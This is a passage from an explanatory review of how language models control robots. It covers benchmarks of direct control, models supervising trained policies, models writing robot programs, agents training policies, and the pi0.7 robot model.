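On the toy tasks, nearly all the models did worse when they trained their own policy than when they wrote a program, although training might seem a good way to make up for a lack of practice. They had to design a sensible score and manage many rounds of training, and mistakes in either could ruin the result. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game that the researchers invented so that no model could have read about it. GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy for the game, even though it did relatively poorly through the other connections.

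Anthropic's overall score for the suite ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. The score is a normalised average over bodies, tasks and connections, excluding steering the Go2 through a trained walking policy. The ranking shows that newer models are better with robots in general, but the score doesn't measure direct control alone, because the average includes tasks in which a trained VLA helped the model.

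### Supervising a trained policy

Every model succeeded far more often on the 40 kitchen tasks with access to MolmoAct than it did alone. Even the older models, which almost never completed a task by direct control, succeeded at a meaningful rate.

But MolmoAct did substantially worse with any of the models supervising it than it did alone. MolmoAct had already learned the movements these tasks required, and the supervisors kept interfering. Mythos Preview, the best model at direct control, was a worse supervisor on these tasks than Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 because it often overrode proposals that would have worked.

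Berman and colleagues also made three new tasks in similar scenes, none of which MolmoAct could complete. On these tasks, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 did better than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of the tasks. The newer Claude models accepted fewer of MolmoAct's proposals than they had on the familiar tasks, while the older ones accepted them at about the same rate. This suggests that the newer models could tell when MolmoAct was going wrong. Each model made only 36 attempts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

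General knowledge therefore helped most in situations the policy's training had not covered. On familiar tasks, a supervisor with more knowledge of the world but less of the movements mostly hindered the policy.

### What the models were missing

The team also changed one condition at a time to find out why the models failed. The most effective change on the arm was adding a cursor, a small red cross on the gripper camera's picture. The model could move it to any point and query what object was there and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success from 3 of 50 attempts (6%) to 16 of 50 (32%), and all the other models also improved substantially.

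The cursor gave the models no information about how to move an arm, so in about a quarter of the attempts, Mythos Preview could already choose good enough movements but lacked the precise positions of objects. A depth map, which shows the distance to every point in the picture, contains much of the information the cursor provides, but it made almost no difference. The models needed a particular distance as a number and were poor at reading it off an image. Even with the cursor, Mythos Preview failed about two thirds of the time.

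*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) is further evidence that perception was a large part of the problem. In that study, a Claude agent that could read the scene's state directly from the simulator completed 84.9% of LIBERO tasks. The agent's set-up also differed in other ways, so better information about the scene may not explain the whole difference.

When models steered the Go2 through its walking policy, the most reliable aid was a compass that gave the robot's heading in degrees. It helped every model the team tried it with. A camera behind and above the robot raised Mythos Preview's navigation score by 10.7 points out of 100 but lowered Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points.

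Runs on the real Go2 illustrate these errors. Opus 4.6, steering with a crosshair drawn on its camera picture, detected a small bin ahead but concluded that it was safe to proceed because the bin was to the left of the crosshair. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it, and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and made the robot charge at the door until somebody stopped it. Neither mistake was due to a lack of general knowledge about bins or glass.

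In another experiment, the team replaced the pictures with written descriptions by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they struggled to get precise spatial information from images. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, so they were already using details that the descriptions left out. General-purpose models can evidently get better at seeing what matters for a movement, even without practising with a robot.

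More reasoning usually didn't help. It made no major difference to any Claude model on the arm, and newer models did worse on the toy tasks with more reasoning. But GPT-5.4 improved at controlling legged robots, and Mythos Preview's navigation score rose from 40.2 at its lowest reasoning setting to 54.1 at its highest. Reasoning seems to help more with deciding where to walk than with moving individual joints.

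Most of the models also seem to have relied mainly on what had just happened, whereas a person learning to use an unfamiliar tool builds up a sense of it over many minutes. When the researchers deleted most of the record of each attempt with the arm, keeping only the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse.

The models could still learn from short practice. On the pendulum, newer Claude models mostly started no better than older ones but improved much more over repeated attempts. In one navigation task, a model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to plan all its commands in advance, without camera feedback. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, while other models needed several. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues concluded that the models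 were learning a particular sequence of commands rather than how to plan in general.

### Butter-Bench and the limits of planning

All these tests required the model to understand a scene and to produce or judge movements. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at the company Andon Labs tried to remove the movement part by using a small wheeled robot that had no arms and ran its own software for mapping and avoiding obstacles. The model only had to choose high-level actions, such as driving a certain distance, taking a photograph, going to a point on the map, or sending somebody a message.

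The robot's job was to deliver butter in an office. The whole job and its five parts were tested separately, with five attempts at each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%. Three people who steered the robot through a web interface, without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand, averaged 95%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro found the packages by the door every time. When a user had moved from the place marked on the map, however, no model noticed and asked where the user was. Models also tended to leave before anyone had confirmed taking the butter. Grok 4 announced its delivery and returned to its charger six seconds later. When models had to divide a route into short stages, they repeatedly picked points in a straight line to the target, regardless of walls. Claude Opus 4.1 completed this task in 60% of attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because failed moves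 sometimes left the robot closer to where it needed to be.

A larger set of motor skills would not have fixed these failures. Extra training for robotics did not fix them either. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had fine-tuned to reason about physical situations, scored 27%. With five attempts at each task, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between models and people was very large.

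Some of the errors occurred because the models lacked information about their own bodies. One drove towards a staircase until the researchers told it that it was a wheeled robot, but a developer cannot list every such constraint in advance. In another case, a model moved closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove over the edge.

The models tested in Butter-Bench are now more than a year old, and later models navigate much better. It is less clear that they have improved at noticing that a person is missing, because most newer robot tests don't measure this.

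### Isola's case that the limits are receding

In August 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *How frontier AI models could leapfrog robotics progress* described progress in robotics as only weakly linked to progress in language models. Existing models already understood commands and recognised objects well enough that a better model did not usually make a better robot. The piece added that a general model might be able to control robots directly above some threshold of capability.

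Four days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola (2026) argued in *Robot-Use Agents* that people should take seriously the possibility of a language model controlling a robot directly. He thinks a model can control a robot like a puppeteer, using it as a tool just as it uses a calculator or a web browser. Researchers had objected that language models were too slow for full control, had poor spatial understanding, and did not understand causes and physics well enough. Isola thinks these limitations are "starting to melt away" with Astra and Anthropic's Fable models.

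His argument is mainly about how quickly robot skills could spread. Developers usually adapt a robot's intelligence to one type of body and run it on the robot itself, which takes a lot of engineering. A general model in a data centre could control a factory arm one day and a car the next, and a software update could connect it to existing devices. Almost all the training would be shared across bodies, and each new body would require very little more.

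Isola also acknowledges that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems. Slow reasoning and limited internet speeds still cause long delays between commands, and a remote model may be less reliable than an established robotic system, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous. He suspects that these limitations can be overcome. His assessment was based on early demonstrations, and more systematic tests soon followed.

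### GPT-6 Astra against trained policies

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, had Astra control simulated robots in all 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. Astra chose where each gripper should go, and ordinary geometric software worked out the joint angles. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which averaged 19.34%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, with the same software, succeeded in 0.88%. Astra and GPT-5.5 both had written descriptions of each task and how it was scored, an advantage the trained policies did not have.

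Astra succeeded mostly on tasks that depend on understanding what to do. It arranged number blocks to make the largest number in 60% of attempts, while no policy exceeded 5%. On a task that required building a tower, it succeeded in 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best policy, and in one attempt it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next. Its overall success rate fell when Zhang and colleagues gave it one recorded example of each of 34 tasks, in pictures or in words.

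The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, compared Astra with policies that had received different amounts of training for the task at hand. All the tests were in simulation:

| Task | Policy's training for it | Astra alone | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and stacking objects with one arm | None | 98% | 36% |
| Multi-step household tasks, new combinations | None | 56% | 4% |
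| Multi-step household tasks, familiar | Included in training | 16% | 12% |
| Single-step household tasks, familiar | Included in training | 28% | 52% |
| Ten tasks with robot hands (score out of 100) | 100 demonstrations each | 16.6 | 44.2 |
| Turning a cylinder in the fingers (share of time on target) | Reinforcement learning for this task | 0.5% | 76.9% |

Each figure in the table comes from only 5 to 50 attempts, but the differences at the two ends of the table are very large. Astra is much better than a policy at tasks neither has practised. Practice gives the policy its biggest advantage on tasks that require continuous contact between fingers and an object.

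The last row is especially informative because each attempt began with the object already in the hand, so Astra didn't have to find it or decide how to pick it up. Astra usually kept hold of the cylinder but hardly turned it. In five attempts at a similar test with a rectangular block, it never dropped the block but turned it too slowly. Keeping an object turning requires some fingers to let go and move while others support it, and Astra rarely changed its grip in this way.

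Astra was also a better supervisor than the models in Anthropic's study. On ten RoboDojo tasks, it succeeded in 26% of attempts alone and 48% when it could correct a trained policy called π0.5. Based on its published results, the policy alone would succeed in about 16% of attempts on the same mix of tasks. Astra wrote or corrected only 14.4% of the movement steps. The team deliberately favoured tasks on which π0.5 was weak, so this result is more comparable to Anthropic's results on its three new tasks than to those on the familiar ones. Astra's supervision could also make the policy worse. In a coffee-mug task, the policy succeeded in three of five attempts alone but in none with Astra supervising.

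### Precision, contact and speed on newer models

Tests on real robots show a similar pattern. Robocurve, a start-up that evaluates robots independently, reported through its investor Y Combinator that Claude Fable 5 could perform simple tasks with real arms, sometimes better than leading open-source VLAs. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) summarises Robocurve's later report, in which Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.1 at basic tasks and cost $0.94 per run against $2.12, but both models failed at tasks that required fine precision. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

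Some apparent failures of skill disappear with a hint. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes simulated tests of four leading models, in which one model recognised a cooking pot but grasped it too awkwardly to lift it. When told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. Any language model's training text mentions that pots have handles, but this model did not use that knowledge until prompted. All four models still scored below a dedicated policy on general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring.

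The data company Toloka tested different ways of connecting a language model, Astra, to a real two-armed robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at an object-selection test when it could look at camera images and adjust its movements, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When Astra had to pick ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts on an easier test.

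Speed remains a serious problem. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that Astra has to stop for seconds at a time to compute its next movement, and quotes the Yale doctoral student Haoxiang You: "Currently it's not very useful." The Galbot Team measured the delay in an extreme case, where Astra had to specify a humanoid's whole-body motion for a trained controller to follow. Thirty seconds of movement took 250 calls to Astra averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three quarter hours in total.

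In five successive attempts on the same obstacle course, the robot never reached the goal. Faster models would make Astra more practical for moving blocks, but speed alone would not have got this robot across the course, because the simulator was paused throughout the delay. Each call had to produce 1,625 consistent numbers for half a second of motion. A trained motion generator completed the course in 13 seconds.

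Newer models have improved on Astra's results. The robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. The success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The new model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by late November language models held the top two places in an index of robot policies, although most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

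Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave each model five practice episodes per task with a simulated G1, then tested it on ten new scenes. Each model could keep only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, including all those that involved playing a toy piano or adding numbers on an abacus. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. This test differs from commanding each joint in turn because the models could reuse their own programs, but the results were much better than July's failed attempts to stand the same type of robot up.

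The household chores went much worse. In 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine. Five practice episodes and a set of notes were enough for a model to play a melody on a toy piano, which requires working out which keys to press and pressing them accurately, but not enough for it to pick up a shirt.

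## Language models that write programs for robots

A model that needs several seconds to choose each movement can instead write a program in advance to choose the movements. Roboticists call this approach *code as policies* because the program is the robot's policy, the rule for choosing its actions. The model writes the program from existing knowledge instead of learning the policy through practice.

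Suppose a robot has to walk to a ball. An object detector finds the ball in the camera picture, and simple geometry converts its position in the picture into the angle φ between the robot's heading and the ball. The program turns the robot at a rate of k × φ and repeats the calculation many times a second, so the robot turns more slowly as it lines up with the ball. Textbooks on control contain this rule, and a language model can easily write it, but the value of k is harder to get from a book. If the picture arrives τ seconds late, the robot will swing from side to side more and more widely once k exceeds π/(2τ), which is about 5 per second for a delay of 0.3 seconds. To choose k, somebody has to measure that robot's delay or try a few values.

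### Project Fetch

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none with much experience with robots, into two teams of four and gave each team a robot dog. Only one team could use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the teams first used the manufacturer's controls to bring a beach ball back to a patch of artificial grass. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), and write a program for steering it. The last task was to write a program that would make the robot fetch the ball without anyone steering.

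The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. There are several ways to do this, and some of the online information about them is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the incorrect information, ruled out the easiest method, and made no progress until the organisers gave them a hint.

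By the end of the day, the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and move it around, but could not bring it back. Two teams on one day are a very small sample. Claude Opus 4.1, the model that team used, could not do the tasks alone. When Anthropic tried it beforehand, it got stuck connecting to the robot.

For the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were connecting to the camera and the lidar, writing a steering program, tracking the robot's path, and detecting the ball. The model did all of them three times. It worked alone, except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task.

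| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks everyone completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Time for all five tasks | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Much of Opus 4.7's code worked the first time, whereas the Claude team had tried many approaches in parallel and written a lot of code it didn't need. Anthropic had not specifically tried to improve its models at robotics, so this large gain came from general training. But all five tasks were mostly software work. The robot could already walk, and the tasks did not include writing the code that moves its legs.

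### Pushing the ball home

Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and had it knock the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to get the ball there. People using a hand controller could return the ball after some practice. Ilie and colleagues describe this as requiring people to see quickly that the ball had gone off course, work out how the error related to their last command, see where the ball was now, and adjust the next push.

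A rule for pushing a ball along an intended line is much harder to write down than the rule for walking to it. If a narrow part of the robot touches a ball with a 20-centimetre radius just 2 centimetres to one side of its centre, the push points about 6 degrees off the intended line (ignoring friction), and after three metres the ball is 30 centimetres off. The robot then has to walk round to a new position without touching the ball and push again, by an amount that depends on how well inflated the ball is and how easily it rolls on that floor. People learn these amounts from their first few bad pushes, but a program has only the values its author put in, unless the author also wrote a procedure for correcting them.

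The model's slowness probably doesn't explain the failure, since a written program runs without waiting for the model. A researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the task was possible to program. The volunteers on the Claude team had fetched the ball by hand that same day, but they couldn't write a program to do it either. Their skill was tacit in Polanyi's sense, at least for the few hours they had.

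Opus 4.7 seems to have had the general outline of the solution but no information about how this ball would respond to this robot. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could succeed with more time and better supporting software, which would mean that the model lacked a chance to practise.

### Who wrote the movements?

A program can be short when someone else has already written functions for the difficult movements. Ashley, Przepióra and colleagues (2026) applied this approach broadly in *RACAS*, using one system to control a wheeled robot, an underwater vehicle, and a jointed robotic limb so new that the language model could not have read about it. To switch robots, they rewrote only the description of the body, the list of four to nine permitted actions, and the task.

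In RACAS, a language model picks one action at a time from a list instead of writing a program. It chooses every 5 to 10 seconds, after asking a second model about the camera picture. RACAS completed every task, each of which was to find or approach an object that started out of sight. The robotic limb took 9.6 steps on average, compared with 22 for random choices and a minimum of 3. Model fees for all the experiments came to less than $100.

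Adding a new robot body took almost no work, but only because an engineer had already turned commands such as "move forwards" into signals for the motors. The tasks also allowed long pauses and did not require the robots to handle objects. Even so, the robots often misjudged whether they were about to hit something, because they could not measure depth directly.

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models depend on such functions by taking them away. Twelve models wrote programs for seven simulated tasks, including lifting a cube, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, and passing an object from one robot arm to another. In the easiest condition, the models had high-level functions written by people and the exact position of every object. The researchers then replaced the exact positions with estimates from camera images. Next, they broke the functions into components, such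 as one that outlines a named object in an image and another that calculates the joint angles for a given hand position. Finally, they removed the examples of how to use the components. Each condition had 100 trials per task.

Average success fell with each step. Crashes account for only part of the decline, which means many other programs ran without error but failed the task.

Seven of the researchers also wrote programs from the basic components, and their programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials. No model matched this in a single attempt, but the comparison favored the researchers, who could test and debug their programs until they worked. Most of the models improved when they could run their code, read the output and revise it. They performed worse with camera images after each attempt than with text output alone, but written descriptions of what had changed in the scene helped.

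Fu and colleagues then searched the successful programs for recurring helper functions and collected nine of them in a library. A system that combined this library with written feedback and drafts from several models did about as well as the researchers' programs, or better, on four of the seven tasks. It used no high-level functions written by people. Models can thus build much of what human designers used to supply, and reuse the functions they build on other tasks.

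### Practice by revising code

The agent in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* learns in the same way, by writing a script, running it in a simulator, reading the results and trying again. In one task, the robot had to put a bowl on a cabinet but failed to lift the bowl. The agent compared coordinates and found that the bowl had moved before the gripper closed, which meant the gripper was pushing it away. The agent then wrote a script to check where the fingers were relative to the rim, and concluded that the gripper had to come straight down.

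The agent solved 70.6% of the LIBERO tasks with at most ten attempts per task, and 84.9% with no limit on attempts. Both figures are the share of tasks for which it eventually found a working script, so they are not comparable to the success rate of a trained policy that gets one attempt at a new scene. The search took between 2 and 25 minutes on average, depending on the type of task, and cost from $0.51 to $5.60.

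The agent failed at peg insertion in all five arrangements it tried, even though the simulator gave it exact positions. The paper attributes this to the model taking seconds to reason, while fine control has to happen in milliseconds. That can't be the whole explanation, because a finished script runs without further input from the model, and later programs have done a similar task on real robots.

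In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs for a real two-armed robot that had to plug a charger into a socket. The researchers varied the help available during development, then froze each program and tested it 30 times:

| Help during development | Success | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 60% | 5.9 hours |
| Written advice and videos of human hands, on request | 73.3% | 3.8 hours |
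| Written advice and robot demonstrations, on request | 86.7% | 3.7 hours |
| Written advice and robot demonstrations, all at the start | 53.3% | 7.2 hours |
| Written advice, robot demonstrations and a simulator, on request | 100% | 2.6 hours |
| Robot demonstrations at the start, then work in a simulator only | 0% | 3.5 hours |

For the robot demonstrations, a person moved the arms through the task by hand while the system recorded video and the arms' positions. These recordings included numbers that written advice lacked, and the model did not have to translate a human hand's movements into a gripper's. Each row comes from a single development run, so repeating the experiment could change the order. Still, the results are what one would expect if text supplies the strategy but not the exact movements.

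The program that scored 0% failed before it reached the socket, because it could not grasp the plug. The model had fitted the program to simulated images, which were cleaner than real ones and lacked the real depth sensor's blind areas at close range.

When it could request both demonstrations and simulation, the same method produced programs for eight tasks, including removing a bottle cap and packing shoes into a box. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%) without help from a person or a language model, taking about one to two and a quarter minutes per attempt. During development, people could reset the scene up to ten times per task. They also gave the demonstrations, and *ACE-CaP-0* does not count that effort.

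### Soft objects and surprises

Soft objects such as towels are difficult for programs because they have no single position that a function can return, and they change shape when the robot touches them. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason why programs written in one go fail. The model has to guess quantities that "appear neither in its training data nor in the prompt", such as how far off the camera's calibration is or which grasps the arm can reach.

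In one approach, the agent first practised in a rough simulation of its workspace. It invented its own tasks, found which ones it failed at, and built a set of movement functions with notes on their limits. It then had ten minutes with the real robot for each type of task. After every real attempt, the agent corrected the simulator to match what had happened and used it to test several possible repairs before choosing one.

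The resulting programs succeeded in 26 of 30 real trials of towel folding, plate handling and barcode scanning, compared with 3 of 30 for the best alternative method. The agent saw no demonstrations. The simulated towel was a crude approximation, but Hu and colleagues argue that an agent can learn workable strategies from a simulator that gets only the general behaviour right. So programs written straight from text do fail at tasks involving contact and soft materials, but a modest amount of trial and error can make up for much of what the text leaves out.

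A program written in advance also handles unforeseen situations poorly. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 330 simulated tasks and five real ones. On the real robot, GPT-6 Astra scored 41% when it wrote a program in advance and 88% when it chose each command during the task. Choosing commands during the task was much slower, with a median of 12.8 minutes per attempt against 3.8. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about the same both ways, because even when it could choose each command during the task, it wrote and ran scripts for almost every one.

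The agents also did better in scenes they had arranged for their own practice than in new scenes that a person set up, so their results in practice may overstate their progress.

Wang and colleagues found that agents could use a library of saved functions and notes to pass on what they had learned. In one simulated task, the model Kimi K3 had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Its own program failed in all ten test scenes because the robot gripped the banana at the wrong angle. With a function saved from an earlier banana task, Kimi K3 succeeded in all ten. Across the hardest set of tasks, the library raised its success rate from 30.1% to 51.9%. The library helped less when a model almost always succeeded or almost always failed without it, and mistakes saved in the library carried over to later tasks.

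Waddle Labs, a start-up backed by Y Combinator, sells a system of this kind. According to the company directory Extruct AI, Waddle's agents divide a goal into smaller tasks, write programs, call VLAs for some movements and check the results, producing a working policy in about 20 minutes. Wang and colleagues' comparison of similar systems lists Waddle's as running on real robots. It lists no independent judge for the system, no controls to separate learning from repeated attempts, and no reported measure of how well its skills carry over to new situations. This makes the 20 minutes difficult to compare with the hours in *ACE-CaP-0*.

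### Agents that train a policy

If no written rule is good enough, an agent can collect practice data and train a neural network on it. When Anthropic's researchers tried both approaches on toy tasks in simulation, models were mostly worse at training networks than at writing programs. One reason is that training code can run without errors and still produce nothing useful. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code wrote simulated training environments. On three of the tasks, 9 out of 10 environments ran without error, but none of them produced a successful policy.

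In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had agents do this work on real two-armed robots. They first asked three agents, based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, to write programs that push a T-shaped block into a target area. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movement were less predictable. Pushing a loose object was also the difficulty with the beach ball.

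For later tasks, the researchers encouraged the agents to train networks as well, through imitation or reinforcement learning. An agent would run the robot, study the recordings, change the training code and try again. When the task was inserting pins into a box, the goal was 50 successes in a row. One agent with one robot took more than an hour and a half to reach near-perfect success, while eight agents with eight robots, sharing their code, took about 40 minutes. Notes from this task helped agents learn to insert a graphics card into a motherboard.

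These times are impressively short, but they exclude some of the work, and the tests were fairly forgiving. A policy could make up to eight tries within one attempt, and for tasks that required precise contact, each attempt could start just before the hardest part. Xiao and colleagues had to prepare each task before the agents could work alone. People set limits on where the robot could move, recorded a few minutes of successes and failures, and gave feedback while the agents wrote programs to recognise success and put everything back in place. This preparation is done once per task, so every new skill requires it.

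Resetting the scene is easy with a pin but difficult with many household jobs. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, concludes that robots can collect their own data at scale only when they can reliably judge the outcome and reset the scene. In QT-Opt, an earlier project, seven robot arms made more than 580,000 attempts to grasp objects in about 800 robot-hours, because a robot can easily check whether it is holding something and drop it again. A robot can't check as easily whether it has washed a cup properly, and somebody has to make the cup dirty again. In AutoRT, also an earlier project, a language model proposed the tasks, and an automatic safety filter rejected only 17 of 31 unsafe proposals, so people had to supervise.

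Agents do not yet clearly make better training decisions than people. The system in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) trains, tests and improves robot policies without an operator. In the one series of policies that Yu measured, it was no better than a person at choosing which version to keep. But *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes RoboCoach, an agent that revised the training code for four real-robot tasks. Its policies succeeded in 68% of trials on average, compared with 51% for reference policies with matched budgets.

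An agent can avoid most resets by collecting its data in simulation. In *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026), an agent turns a request and one recorded calibration episode into a simulated version of the task, writes a program that performs it, and generates as many examples as needed. On a real robot, policies trained only on these examples did as well as policies trained on the same number of teleoperated ones. The first hour of data for a task costs $107, compared with a quote of $117 for teleoperation in China and $290 for labour alone in North America. About $26 of the $107 is a one-time setup cost, so a second hour would cost around $80.

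## Robot models on tasks they were not trained for

Developers of general robot models train a single VLA on many tasks and robots, hoping that a new task will need only an instruction and no new data. Earlier VLAs could reach for an object whose name was new to them, but *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could not perform new tasks and often struggled with familiar ones without fine-tuning.

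Ai and colleagues describe π0.7, a model that the US start-up Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. (The company also made π0.5, the policy that GPT-6 Astra supervised in the Galbot Team's tests.) π0.7 can do some things that nobody deliberately trained it to do, but people disagree about how new those things are.

### From camera image to joint movement

π0.7 receives pictures from up to four cameras: one facing forwards, one on each wrist and, on some robots, one at the back. Each camera supplies up to six frames taken a second apart, so the model has a short memory of what has just happened. A vision encoder turns the pictures into lists of numbers and compresses all the frames from one camera to the size of a single frame.

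These numbers go into the *backbone* along with the robot's joint positions and the written instruction. The backbone is Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Google trained it on text and images, and Physical Intelligence then trained it further on robot data. Anything π0.7 learned from text comes mainly from the backbone.

A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the *action expert*, takes the backbone's internal activity as input and produces the movements. It outputs 50 actions at a time, each a set of targets for the joints or the grippers. It starts with 50 random actions and corrects all of them together in five steps. Each step replaces the current actions x with x + v/5, where v is the correction the network predicts from x, the pictures and the instruction.

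This method, called *flow matching*, helps when a task has more than one good solution. Suppose the gripper reaches round the left side of a cup in half the demonstrations and round the right side in the other half. A network that learned to predict the average would drive the gripper straight into the cup. A flow-matching network can go left from one random draft and right from another.

Most of the robots carry out 50 actions a second, so each 50-action sequence covers one second of movement. The robot performs the first 15 or 25 actions, then switches to a newer sequence. A simple controller pushes each joint towards its target with a force of roughly k₁ × (target − current angle) − k₂ × (current speed), where the second term keeps the joint from overshooting.

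π0.7 takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to compute a sequence. Its developers simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training, so the model can allow for the robot's movement while it computes. Unlike a general-purpose model controlling a robot directly, π0.7 is therefore unlikely to fail from slowness.

### Learning from failed attempts

Developers often throw away clumsy demonstrations, because a network that learns from both good and bad examples tends to produce something in between. Physical Intelligence kept them, along with failed attempts and recordings of its older models, and labelled each attempt with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at each moment.

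Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to raise log π_θ(a | o, C), the log-probability of the recorded actions a given the observations o and the context C, which includes these labels. The network can therefore learn what a fold of quality 2 looks like from a bad fold with that score, which need not make its good folds worse. When the robot is working, its operators always ask for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about the fastest 15% of recorded attempts reached. They can also strengthen the labels' effect. At each step, the network computes one correction with the labels, u, and one without them, v, and then uses u + β(u − v), with β between 1.3 and 2.2.

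Ai and colleagues tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked their demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on all of them, with and without labels. Performance kept improving as they added worse data with labels, but adding data without labels could make the model worse.

The context also contains a written description of the next step and sometimes *subgoal images*, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later. A picture of the gripper on the fridge handle shows how to grip it, which the instruction "Open the fridge door" does not specify. A separate 14-billion-parameter model generates these images in about 1.25 seconds while the robot keeps moving. During training, the developers randomly left out parts of the context, so π0.7 can also work without them.

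### One model against several specialists

Physical Intelligence had earlier used reinforcement learning to fine-tune separate models for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. π0.7 succeeded about as often as each of these specialists at its own task. It also got more done per hour than the specialists at assembling boxes and folding varied laundry, which was tested with a button-up shirt. On other tasks, such as making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling vegetables, it did nearly as well as models the company had fine-tuned on demonstrations.

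None of these tasks was new to π0.7, and its training data included recordings of the reinforcement-learning specialists. When Ai and colleagues trained a version without any recordings of models at work, it did worse on every task they compared. So the general model still relied on the specialists' practice. The specialists had practiced each task separately, and the recordings made that practice part of the shared training for later tasks.

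### Folding shirts with heavier arms

The company had collected most of its folding demonstrations on a light two-armed robot. It then tried π0.7 on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, have imprecise grippers and are hard to steer by remote control. The model had been trained on laundry folding and on other tasks with these arms, but not on folding laundry with them.

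Each attempt began with a T-shirt flat on the table. To succeed, the robot had to complete three folds, each aligned to within five inches, and get full marks for the neatness of the result. π0.7 with subgoal images succeeded in 80% of attempts.

Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators did the same task with the same arms. They averaged 375 hours of experience across all robots, including a lot with the light robot, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. They had three attempts each, with no warm-up, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. On the measure that gives credit for partial progress, they scored 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%.

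The near-tie is less exact than it looks. Ai and colleagues do not report how many attempts the robot made, and no whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%. The people were also using an awkward tool for the first time, and would probably have improved with an afternoon's practice. Still, the result shows that π0.7 handled the change of arms roughly as well as skilled operators did at first.

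π0.7 also changed its technique in two ways that a model replaying recorded movements could not have. Operators of the light robot tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it, but on the UR5e, π0.7 lowered the gripper vertically, which suits those arms better. It put shirts into a bag with a single UR5e arm, although the demonstrators had used a second arm to hold the bag open.

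### The sweet potato and the coach

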